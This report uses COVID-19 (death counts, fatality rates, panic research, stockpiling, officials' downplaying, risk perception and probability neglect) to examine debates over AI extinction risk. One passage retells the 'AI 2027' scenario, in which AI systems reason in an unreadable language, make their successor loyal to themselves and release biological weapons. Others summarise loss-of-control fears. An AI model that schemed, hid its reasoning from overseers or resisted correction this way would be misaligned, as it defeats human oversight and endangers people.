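# Panic, Risk Communication and Over-reaction: COVID-19 as a Reference for AI Risk

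## The pandemic, the AI warnings and the terms needed

COVID-19, the disease behind the pandemic that began at the end of 2019, is often cited in arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), but people draw opposite lessons from it. Some see a warning that experts and officials dismissed until late. For example, in *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026), the head of an AI start-up, asks readers to think back to February 2020 and places AI in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger. Others see fear that led to harmful policy. Lind (2026) takes this view in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, where "panic" loosely means more fear than the writer thinks warranted. Roger Bate takes the same view in Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, where he gives Covid as a reason to doubt that regulators can resist politicisation.

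### The pandemic in outline

On 31 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, a city in the Chinese province of Hubei, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. A timeline published by the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, shows how little anyone could be sure of in the following weeks (WHO, 2020). China shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 12 January, and officials confirmed the first case outside China, in Thailand, a day later. On 14 January WHO's technical lead said that there may have been limited transmission between people, and by 22 January a WHO mission had evidence of transmission. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. On 30 January the committee met again and agreed that it was, and WHO declared an international emergency. By that day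 there were 7,818 confirmed cases worldwide, only 82 of them outside China.

By then China had locked down Wuhan and other cities in Hubei, a quarantine larger than any before it, according to Africanews' *A look back on five years of COVID-19* (2024). WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, almost six weeks after the emergency declaration, and gave "alarming levels of inaction" as one of its reasons for concern. Economies started to lock down around that date, according to the website Materiality Tracker, and the most severe global contraction since the 1930s followed.

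Vaccines reached the public around the turn of 2021. WHO (2023) reported that by May 2023 health services had given 13.3 billion doses and 82% of adults over 60 had completed the initial course, though coverage varied by region. At its fifteenth meeting, on 4 May 2023, the emergency committee cited falling deaths, fewer admissions to hospital and intensive care, and high immunity in the population, and advised a move to long-term management. WHO's director-general accepted the advice and ended the emergency, though the virus was still circulating.

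### Reported deaths and excess deaths

Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) at 22.1 million for the same period. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths and total mortality 17.9% above the expected level. Excess deaths had fallen to 3.3 million in 2023.

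WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) gives several reasons why the two counts differ. A reported death needs a test, or at least a doctor who names COVID-19 as the cause, and many people died without either. Excess deaths also include people who died of something else because hospitals were overwhelmed or because they avoided care. The total is lower because people moved around less, so fewer died on the roads or of seasonal flu. A few countries had fewer deaths than expected for this reason. The excess figure therefore combines the effects of the virus with the good and bad effects of the response, and it cannot alone show how many people would have died had governments done nothing.

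The excess-death figure is also an estimate, and a rough one for much of the world. Many countries do not register deaths well enough to compute an excess, so WHO fits a statistical model to countries with good records and applies it to the rest, which differ in health care, age structure and the timing of outbreaks. PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) reports an earlier WHO estimate for 2020 and 2021 alone, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million.

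The choice of death count can reverse an argument. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists predicted catastrophes that never came. He includes a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions, and contrasts it with the 7 million people COVID-19 killed over three years. By WHO's estimate of excess deaths, that forecast was nearly right.

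### How deadly an infection was

The infection fatality rate is the share of all infected people who die of the disease. Early in an outbreak nobody knows it, because nobody knows how many people have caught the virus. Officials have the case fatality rate, which is deaths divided by *reported* cases. It is usually higher than the infection fatality rate because tests tend to find people who are already very ill.

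*Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* (Levin, Hanage and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many people in New York City had been infected by spring 2020, using a survey that tested blood samples for antibodies left by past infection. About 1.6 million of the city's 8 million residents had caught the virus, but the city had recorded only 220,000 cases. About 17,000 people had died, which is roughly 8% of reported cases (the paper rounds this to a tenth) but only 1% of infections.

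Age mattered more than anything else about a patient that these studies measured. Levin and colleagues pooled studies from advanced economies and found that one line described the pattern well:

log₁₀(IFR) = −3.27 + 0.0524 × age

where IFR is the infection fatality rate in per cent. Each additional year of age adds the same amount to the logarithm, so the risk itself multiplies: it doubles about every six years and grows tenfold about every nineteen. A larger analysis, *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), drew on 718 age-specific antibody surveys from 36 countries and let the curve bend, since very young children face a slightly higher risk than seven-year-olds. Its estimates for the period before vaccines were these:

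| Age | Infection fatality rate | About one death in |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0023% | 43,000 infections |
| 30 | 0.057% | 1,700 infections |
| 60 | 1.0% | 100 infections |
| 90 | 20% | 5 infections |

A single figure for a whole country therefore depends heavily on how old its people are. The same analysis found that national rates differed by a factor of more than 30, and that age structure accounted for 74% of the variation among the 39 countries where the researchers could check. The median rate across countries also fell, from 0.47% in April 2020 to 0.31% at the start of 2021, probably because treatment improved.

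The infection fatality rate of COVID-19 was not settled in 2020. Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, estimated a median of 0.27% across 51 locations, or 0.23% after correcting for the type of antibody test. Other estimates ranged from 0.6% in Geneva to above 2% in northern Italy. Part of the difference came from age, which Ioannidis had not adjusted for. But a government reading this literature in the first year could find credible estimates that differed several-fold, and how much disruption seemed justified depended in part on which estimate it believed.

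### From advice to lockdown

Restrictions are the non-drug measures against infection. The mildest are advice, such as to keep your distance or work from home if you can. Stronger measures include isolating people who are ill, setting rules on masks, limiting gatherings, and closing schools and businesses. A lockdown, in the strict sense, is a legally binding order for most people to stay at home. Many writers and some studies use the word for almost any compulsory measure. This causes considerable confusion, because evidence about closing schools or wearing masks does not show whether a stay-at-home order works.

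### What people fear from advanced AI

Warnings about AI catastrophe usually concern misuse or loss of control. Misuse means people use AI to do harm they could not have done without it, such as making a biological weapon. Loss of control means AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The worst outcome either might lead to is extinction, the death of all humans.

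*AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, shows how the steps might connect. *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026), which again uses "panic" loosely, this time as a recommendation, retells the scenario as follows. By the middle of 2027, AI systems at a leading company are doing a week's research overnight. By autumn they reason in a language no human can read, and staff catch them making their successor loyal to themselves. The company carries on because China is two months behind. In 2030 the AI releases biological weapons, and most of humanity dies within hours. A scenario like this illustrates a mechanism without estimating its probability.

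Many of the people who give such warnings work in the industry. Some of them say that AI could kill all humans within the decade (Brown, 2026, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Scripps News). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*. That category includes outcomes short of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives no percentage but expects everyone to die if anyone builds a superhuman AI. In 2015, Sam Altman of OpenAI called such a system the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, though he has since sounded more hopeful.

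The critics make different arguments. Marcus (2026) wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* after a former employee's resignation post drew wide coverage that September. The article rejects the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, also separates AI safety from AI doom. Lewis's article for CSIS goes much further, calling the existential threat "nonsense" and the latest in a series of panics (in the loose sense). Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings help the companies by advertising how powerful their product is.

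Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to locate the disagreement more exactly. They used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the pessimists, argues that permanent control would require software with no faults for a century or more, in a system that rewrites itself, and that a failure would allow no second attempt. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher on the optimistic side, expects gradual development in which defences keep up with attacks, much as spam filters do. The study is more useful for showing where the arguments diverge than for estimating how many experts hold each view, because one podcast's guests are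 not a sample of expert opinion.

AI capability in late 2026 is high and rising fast. In February, Shumer described giving an AI system a plain-English description of an app, leaving for four hours and coming back to finished software that the system had tested itself. In the autumn, OpenAI published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. Bregman reports that in November the research group METR concluded, after an investigation inside Anthropic, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's own AI led 26% of the company's AI research tasks in August, up from 1% in March.

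Bregman takes this as a reason to trust the people who forecast it. Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks on their own, while an engineer who checked 26 predictions by the sceptic Ed Zitron found that all but one were wrong. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues almost the opposite, that most predictions by people who work in AI have failed and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Comparing one good forecaster with one bad one does not settle this disagreement. The record since 2021 is strong evidence against the claim that AI would stop improving, but much weaker evidence about whether a very capable system would turn on its makers, which is where LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree.

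### Hazard, estimated risk and perceived risk

A hazard is something that can do harm, such as a virus or an AI system able to design one. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. In New York City in spring 2020, about one resident in five caught the virus and about one in a hundred of those died, so the risk of death for an average resident was about 0.2%. The hazard was the same for everybody, but the risk varied greatly with age. Based on the figures in the table, an infected ninety-year-old was nearly 9,000 times as likely to die as an infected seven-year-old.

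Estimated risk is what analysts calculate from data and models. For COVID-19 they used blood samples and death records, and their estimates still differed several-fold. There are no comparable data for extinction by AI, and Amodei's 10 to 25% is a personal judgement. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive, so the expected number of deaths depends on its probability. A 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths, more than three times the pandemic's excess deaths, while a chance of one in 10,000 means 800,000.

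Perceived risk is how likely and how bad people think the harm is. It can be higher or lower than the estimated risk, but the estimate can also be wrong, so anyone who calls the public's fear excessive may need to defend the estimate they are relying on. Perceived risk can also change quickly. Shumer recalls that in February 2020, someone stockpiling toilet paper would have seemed to be spending too much time in an odd corner of the internet, and that about three weeks later the whole world had changed. The virus was much the same, but people were more likely to encounter it and were paying more attention to it.

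## What panic is and whether the public panics

Whether Shumer's stockpiler was panicking depends on what the word means. In the strict sense, panic is behaviour in which people flee or grab things out of fear, ignore others and make their own position worse. In a moral panic, social hostility toward a supposed threat surges out of proportion to the harm. Lind and Bregman use the word loosely and are concerned only with how much fear is warranted. Evidence that crowds rarely stampede therefore does not refute Lind, who objects to the fear and the policy that followed from it.

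### Panic as behaviour

The classic definition of panic comes from the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, who in 1954 described it as an acute fear reaction in which people lose self-control and then flee without regard for reason or social ties. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, gives the example of parents who abandon their young children to save themselves. To panic, people must also believe that they can escape. Miners trapped by a collapse do not panic in this sense, because they see no way out.

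Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, which has spent decades studying how people behave in floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and fires. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quotes him as saying he would struggle to name more than a very few marginal cases of panic in nearly 700 field studies. One of the field's best-known studies is of a 1977 fire at a Kentucky supper club that killed about 165 people. The sociologist Norris Johnson found that the customers at first lined up calmly at the exits. Some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables once smoke and flames came in, but most stayed orderly and many helped others. Clarke thinks more would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner. According to Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, people in larger groups were more likely to die in that fire, probably because they spent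 time looking for one another.

News reports of panic are poor evidence that it happened. A Swedish radio station once broadcast a fictional news programme about a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers then surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10% had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had done anything about it, and nobody had fled.

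This research has limits. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there is no statistical rate of panic. Much of the evidence comes from survivors, who may describe their own conduct generously. After a nightclub fire in Rhode Island in 2003, survivors said that they had not panicked but that the people around them had. Those accounts could be checked against the bodies, which showed no sign of blows from people fighting their way out. In one counter-example, a researcher who happened to be in the Tower of London when a bomb went off in 1974 reported that 20 of the 80 people in the room panicked and another 20 acted in a confused way.

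A more serious limit on applying these findings to COVID-19 is that most of these disasters last minutes or hours and people can turn to each other for help, whereas in an epidemic other people are the source of danger. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) admits that disaster sociology lacks the data to settle whether its findings apply to epidemics, and turns to the historian Samuel Cohn, who surveyed hundreds of epidemics over 2,000 years. Cohn found that before the nineteenth century only the Black Death led to violence or persecution, and only in Germany and the Low Countries. This record is mostly reassuring, although later outbreaks of plague, cholera and smallpox also led to violence or persecution.

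### Gunshots, toilet paper and staying at home

The economist Scott Sumner argued on Econlib in 2021 that panic is often sensible. He imagined hearing gunshots in Central Park and running the other way. His example is not panic by the strict definition, because running improves the runner's chances and harms nobody. Clarke makes the same point about the people who ran from the falling towers of the World Trade Center. But if hundreds of people run for one narrow gate, they can block it and leave everyone worse off, even though each may have good reason to hurry.

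The shortages of March 2020 looked more like the crowd at the gate. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2020), in *Preparing for a pandemic*, used barcode records of everything that 17,093 British households bought in the shops. Spending on staples such as pasta and tinned food peaked on 14 March, nine days before lockdown, at more than 80% above its average for January and February. To find out whether a few people were hoarding, the researchers compared the four weeks before lockdown with the same weeks in 2019. They treated the average quantity bought, Q, as the share of days on which a household buys a product, E, multiplied by the amount it buys on those days, q. The change is then

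ΔQ = q × ΔE + E × Δq + ΔE × Δq

where E and q are the 2019 values. The term with ΔE alone measures more frequent buying, the term with Δq alone measures bigger purchases, and the last term covers the overlap.

Across the 30 products whose sales rose most, more frequent buying accounted for 70% of the increase on average. About three-quarters of that came from more households buying the product, and most of the rest came from households buying it repeatedly. The market research firm Kantar found that only 6% of liquid-soap buyers and 3% of dry-pasta buyers took home "extraordinary" amounts (Which?, 2020). Supermarkets responded by limiting purchases per customer, but O'Connell and colleagues calculate that a two-item limit throughout the four weeks would have cut the average rise only from 44% to 34%.

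Most of these shoppers were not panicking in the strict sense. They expected to be stuck at home and knew that others expected the same, which gave them another reason to buy before the shelves emptied. Their buying did put other people at a disadvantage. Purchases of the affected products rose by 55% among households of the highest social grade and by 30% among those of the lowest, so better-off families built up larger stocks.

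Ordinary demand can cause much of a shortage, as it did with toilet paper in the United States. Sales rose by 845% on 11 and 12 March, according to Inquirer News' *Wiped out of toilet paper?* (2020). Before the pandemic, workplaces and other commercial buyers accounted for about half of all sales. When people stayed at home they needed more household rolls, and factories could not simply redirect office rolls, which are made from different pulp on different machines. The manufacturer Georgia-Pacific estimated that staying at home all day raises a household's use by 40%.

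Stockpiling caused the March spike, which was far too large to be explained by the shift in demand from workplaces to homes and came while most offices and schools were still open. In the second half of April, demand was only 27% above normal, according to The Express Tribune, but 48% of grocery stores still ran out at some point on 19 April. The shift to homes was large enough to account for all of that extra demand, although some households were probably also using up what they had stored. These figures do not give a single split between hoarding and relocated demand for the whole shortage.

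Many people also stayed at home before any government ordered them to. They were often afraid, but staying home lowered the risk to themselves and to anyone they might have infected, which is close to the opposite of panic. Sumner, who uses the word loosely, credits this kind of "panic" with protecting the residents of his mother's apartment complex in Tucson, where only a handful of several hundred people caught the virus.

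### Officials who fear panic

If the public seldom panics, officials who expect panic may do harm. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that people in power may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. In this report, their term "elite panic" means officials' fear that the public will panic, and the withholding of information or excessive control that follows. Clarke and Chess draw on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, but call their argument "evocative, not definitive". It offers a way to interpret cases but does not measure how often elite panic occurs.

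On 7 February 2020, US president Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the COVID-19 virus spread through the air, while saying in public that it was no worse than seasonal flu, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump told Woodward he intentionally downplayed virus risks* (2020). On 19 March he told Woodward that he had always wanted to play the virus down, adding, "I still like playing it down, because I don't want to create a panic." His press secretary later denied that he had downplayed the virus and said he "was expressing calm", PolitiFact reported.

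The remark is good evidence that Trump understated the danger on purpose, but weaker evidence of why. The broadcaster NPR, introducing a report by Keith (2020), said the stated motive did not ring true, given Trump's messaging over the previous four years. Sumner thinks the administration worried specifically that people would stop going out and spending, and so cause a recession. If so, it feared people's efforts to avoid infection, which are not panic in the strict sense.

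WHO was cautious about words that might cause fear. In February 2020 it avoided the virus's official name, which contains "SARS", because the name could create "unnecessary fear for some populations, especially in Asia" (WHO, *Naming the coronavirus disease (COVID-19) and the virus that causes it*). On 24 February its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the word "pandemic" did not yet fit the facts but might well cause fear (Axios, *WHO says coronavirus is not yet a pandemic*, 2020). This is a milder case than Trump's, because WHO had already declared an international emergency and, at the same briefing, urged countries to prepare (Scientific American, *WHO Says Coronavirus Is Not Yet a Pandemic*, 2020). When WHO adopted the word in March, Ghebreyesus said he had been careful with it because misuse could cause unreasonable fear or make people accept that the fight was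 over (PAHO, 2020).

Fear of panic can lead officials to under-react. Because they expect people to behave badly, they treat announcing an early, uncertain sign of danger as a harm in itself and wait for firmer evidence. They may also avoid precautions that people would notice. Palladium quotes a nurse in Wuhan who wrote in January 2020 that hospital staff could not wear protective clothing because it "might stir up panic". People who have heard nothing alarming carry on as usual, and the virus spreads. If infections double every four days, a twelve-day delay leaves eight times as many. The government then needs harsher measures than it would have earlier, and it must ask for help from people it has just told not to worry.

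New York's health commissioner, Royal Copeland, followed much of this course in 1918. In August he saw no danger of an influenza epidemic, and on 1 October he announced that the disease "had been checked". Five days later the city recorded 2,070 new cases in 24 hours, but he took another week to admit there was an emergency. Such cases are suggestive, but officials may also delay because they are unsure of the facts or want to protect the economy or themselves.

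Some reassurance is still justified. One reader who disagreed with Sumner imagined a bomb threat in a packed auditorium, where announcing the truth might cause a deadly crush and a plausible lie might get everyone out calmly. This is a fair objection to telling people everything at once, but it depends on having few exits and very little time, and an epidemic usually leaves days to act and many ways to do so. Empty shelves are a better example. The Institute for Fiscal Studies reported a suggestion, prompted by research it had published, that telling shoppers what retailers were doing to maintain supplies could help prevent shortages. Such reassurance is true and removes a reason to buy early.

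### Moral panic and the problem of disproportion

The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the model of moral panic in 1972, from the British reaction to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, summarise its stages. A fairly minor incident attracts exaggerated news coverage. Politicians and other public figures, whom Cohen called "moral entrepreneurs", condemn the people involved as a threat to society's values. Experts then offer diagnoses and remedies, and institutions respond with punishment, surveillance or new laws, which often outlast the panic. The people blamed, usually a marginal group, become "folk devils".

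Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into five criteria in their 1994 book *Moral Panics*:

- **Concern:** people are more worried than before about a group or its conduct.
- **Hostility:** they treat that group as an enemy.
- **Consensus:** a substantial part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- **Disproportion:** the concern is greater than the actual harm would justify.
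- **Volatility:** the concern appears suddenly and can fade just as fast.

An observer can check four of these from how people behave, using surveys, news coverage and laws. Disproportion also requires an estimate of the threat. A researcher can compare headlines about a crime wave with the number of crimes, but there is nothing to count for AI extinction, and the two sides dispute the size of the threat. A critic who calls the alarm a moral panic has already assumed that the threat is small, so the label is not evidence that it is. The same problem arose with COVID-19 in early 2020, when its fatality rate was still unsettled.

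### Is AI alarm a moral panic?

An older version of the charge is "technopanic", a moral panic about a new technology. The researcher Alice Marwick used the term in 2008 for the alarm over sexual predators on the social network MySpace. Luccioni and LaCroix mention similar alarm about the early internet and teenagers' text messages, which drew attention away from more serious problems such as privacy and consent. Lewis applies much the same reasoning to AI in an article for CSIS.

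A history of false alarms is a reason to ask for evidence, but it is a poor guide to how likely the next alarm is to be false. The early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol turned out to be right, so nobody calls them a panic, and a list of past panics leaves them out.

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI alarm is an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's model, the alarm comes from outsiders who condemn a marginal group. With AI, they argue, the main proponents are the chief executives, chief scientists and big investors of the companies building it, and the folk devil is an imagined, all-powerful version of their own products. They say the alarm helps these companies by advertising the product's power, as Serazio also argues, and by supporting costly licensing rules that large firms can afford more easily than small ones. It also draws attention away from present harms such as strain on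 power grids, water use and the taking of creative work without permission.

The thesis is strongest in explaining who benefits from the warnings. A company invites suspicion when it says its product may end civilisation while asking for more money and electricity to build it, and the present harms need attention whether or not AI threatens extinction. But benefiting from a warning does not prove that the benefit motivated it. Altman gave his warning in 2015, years before OpenAI had a product to sell. Yudkowsky wants nobody to build a superhuman AI, and the industry would lose most of its future business if governments took that advice. There is also little sign of the consensus that Goode and Ben-Yehuda require, as the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied were divided.

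Luccioni and LaCroix also describe the feared system as "fictional", which assumes the answer to the question in dispute. The system does not exist yet, but the warnings are about what companies may build next. Whether insiders are sincere or self-interested does not determine whether they are right. A reader who distrusts their motives has good reason to give their testimony less weight, but a profit motive does not weaken Yampolskiy's argument that control would have to work without a single failure.

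## How people judge an unfamiliar danger

People facing a new danger seldom have death statistics to go by, and when they do, they tend to weigh other factors too. Psychologists have studied these other factors mainly with the psychometric method, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

*Rating the Risks*, an early study by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, covered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Students, members of two civic groups and a panel of experts gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. The experts' scores correlated closely with the number of people each hazard killed in a year, but the scores from the students and civic groups correlated with it only moderately.

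Part of the gap came from fear of disasters. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it happening in the following year were about 2 million to one. The comparison is a little unfair to the public, since the study's figure excludes later deaths from cancer, which respondents may have counted.

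The researchers also asked people to rate each hazard on nine scales, including how voluntary, controllable, familiar and deadly it was. Nuclear power came at or near the bad end of all nine. Many of the scales rose and fell together: people who thought a risk was voluntary usually also thought it was well known and controllable. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measurements, reduced the nine scales to two factors. In simplified form,

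rating of hazard *i* on scale *j* ≈ aⱼ × Dᵢ + bⱼ × Uᵢ

where D is the hazard's score on dread, U is its score on unfamiliarity, and a and b show how strongly each scale reflects the two factors. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it seems new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science.

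Slovic's 1987 paper in *Science*, *Perception of Risk*, placed 81 hazards on a map with these two axes. Dread mattered more. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the greater people judged its risk to be and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

The paper also explains why a small accident can cause a large public reaction. Slovic attributed this to the accident's "signal value", meaning how much it seems to reveal about worse to come. A train crash may kill many people but cause little wider alarm, because people know roughly how often trains crash. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation and wider opposition to nuclear power. Such a reaction can be reasonable, because the first serious failure of a new system can be good evidence that its designers have misjudged it, while one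 more train crash barely changes an accident rate based on a century of records.

### Where a new virus and AI fall on the map

A novel virus has most of the features that raise both scores. It is invisible, it can kill, people do not choose to catch it, and scientists know little about it at first. It also has high signal value. In January 2020, the people who worried about the few cases outside China did so because of what those cases implied.

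However, the two-factor map fits COVID-19 only roughly. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed American ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For all four, ratings of catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and dread went together, as did ratings of being unknown to the public and being unknown to scientists. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. People can evidently dread a disease and still feel they have some control over whether they catch it, for example by staying at home.

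Among recent studies, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides the best direct measurement of how people judge the risk of AI. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards. Generative AI was the only one that scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Yet the workers rated it and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven, well below malware and stolen passwords. Across the hazards, perceived risk rose with dread but had little relation to unfamiliarity.

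These results provide little evidence about fear of extinction, because the questionnaire defined generative AI as tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images and video, and compared it with phishing rather than with nuclear war or a pandemic. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which uses a large American survey, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but takes this from the theory as an assumption. An AI system that nobody could switch off would plausibly score near the extreme on both factors, as nuclear power did. Those scores would predict strong public alarm, but because they measure how people feel about a hazard, they cannot show how likely it is to kill them.

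### Probability neglect

Strong feelings may also make people react to how bad an outcome would be and hardly weigh how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this tendency in *Probability Neglect* (2002).

The best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked separate groups how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and then compared this with the chance of losing $20. The median answers were these:

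| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |

The probability is 99 times higher in the right-hand column. People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the likelier loss of money, but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid the likelier shock. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock, and who scaled that amount by probability, would pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one. Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar pattern with pleasant outcomes: people preferred a less exciting prize when they were certain to get it, but a more exciting one when the chance was small.

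These were answers to hypothetical questions, and a later experiment casts some doubt on whether people treat shocks differently from other harms. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), participants chose between lotteries in which they could receive real shocks. They distorted the probabilities in much the same way as people in earlier studies who faced losing money. The researchers concluded that this distortion does not depend on the kind of harm. People probably misjudge small chances, but it is less clear that frightening outcomes make them ignore probability altogether.

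Researchers could easily mistake something else for probability neglect. In a German survey on AI, how likely people thought a scenario was had little or no correlation with how risky or beneficial they thought it was, according to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*. This could be neglect, but if respondents took "risky" to mean "bad if it happens", there is no reason to expect the two answers to be related.

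### Sunstein's two columns

In late February 2020, Sunstein applied the idea of probability neglect to the coronavirus in a column for Bloomberg Opinion. He admitted that nobody could yet specify the size of the threat, but wrote that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". He thought the disease could trigger probability neglect because it was new and could be fatal. Most people in North America and Europe, he wrote, did not need to worry much about catching it, even if they were travelling to Italy. He expected needless cancellations and falling share prices unless the disease was soon contained, and advised officials to calm people by telling them how low the probability was.

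Anchorage Daily News (2020) had published a similar explanation on 1 February, blaming how easily people remembered Ebola and Zika. When the United States had only 12 confirmed cases, an article in The New York Times also warned that emotions can bias people's judgement of danger.

On 26 March Sunstein published a second column, *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful*, which used numerical estimates to support precautions even at a major economic cost. Research suggests that Americans want about $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so 10,000 people would together want $10 million to accept a risk expected to kill one of them. American regulators use roughly this figure as the value of preventing one death. The economists Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam had estimated that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million deaths over seven months, a benefit of $17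 trillion at $10 million per death. After adjusting for the age of those saved, the benefit was still more than $8 trillion, or about $60,000 per household. A second team, led by Linda Thunström, estimated the net benefit of stricter distancing at about $5 trillion, though a very slow economic recovery could eliminate it.

The two columns do not flatly contradict each other, because the first was mainly about personal fear and the second about public policy, and it is right to change your mind when the estimates change. When the first column appeared, the average American's chance of already having the virus was indeed small. The second column also relied on forecasts, so it does not prove that the precautions did more good than harm.

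The first column's diagnosis is hard to support, because showing that people are neglecting a probability requires knowing roughly what it is, and Sunstein had just said that nobody did. He used the current risk of infection as his benchmark, but someone cancelling a holiday or stocking up on food in February had reason to think about the next few months. A person could be afraid because they had overlooked the probability or because they expected it to rise quickly, and a columnist could not tell which from how frightened they looked.

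*Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* (Sieroń, 2020) rejects Sunstein's February diagnosis and suggests looking for bias instead among people who played the threat down. They may have failed to grasp how fast an epidemic can grow. This explanation also needs evidence, but unlike Sunstein's, it can be tested without knowing how deadly the virus is.

### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If cases double every *d* days, the number after *t* days is

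N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/d)

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to expect exponential growth to follow something closer to a straight line. Suppose cases rise from 1,000 to 2,000 in three days. Someone who expects another 1,000 every three days will predict 6,000 cases on day 15, but continued doubling gives 32,000. At that rate, a week's delay in responding multiplies cases by about five, and a two-week delay by about 25. Growth eventually slows as people change their behaviour and fewer remain to be infected, but a delay does the most damage early in the epidemic.

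*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, even though their guesses for the early days were higher.

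The other two studies tried to correct the bias. In one, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Compared with the control group, their guesses curved upward more and they supported social distancing more. In the last study, everybody learned the current case count and the doubling time, then predicted the count 15 days ahead. Half worked towards the answer in three-day steps. Their final predictions were 173% higher than those of people who guessed in one go, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more.

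The last result is the most telling. Both groups had the same facts, so the benefit came from working through them. But Lammers and colleagues measured opinions straight after the exercise and did not check whether participants later stayed at home. Greater support also does not show better judgement, since a lesson in doubling would raise support for a measure whether or not the measure worked.

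### Misjudging the risk in both directions

In July 2020, Gallup and the investment firm Franklin Templeton asked Americans how COVID-19 deaths were divided by age. On average, respondents overestimated the share of deaths among people under 45, putting it at about 30% when it was 2.7%. They underestimated the share among people 55 and over, putting it at just over half when it was 92%.

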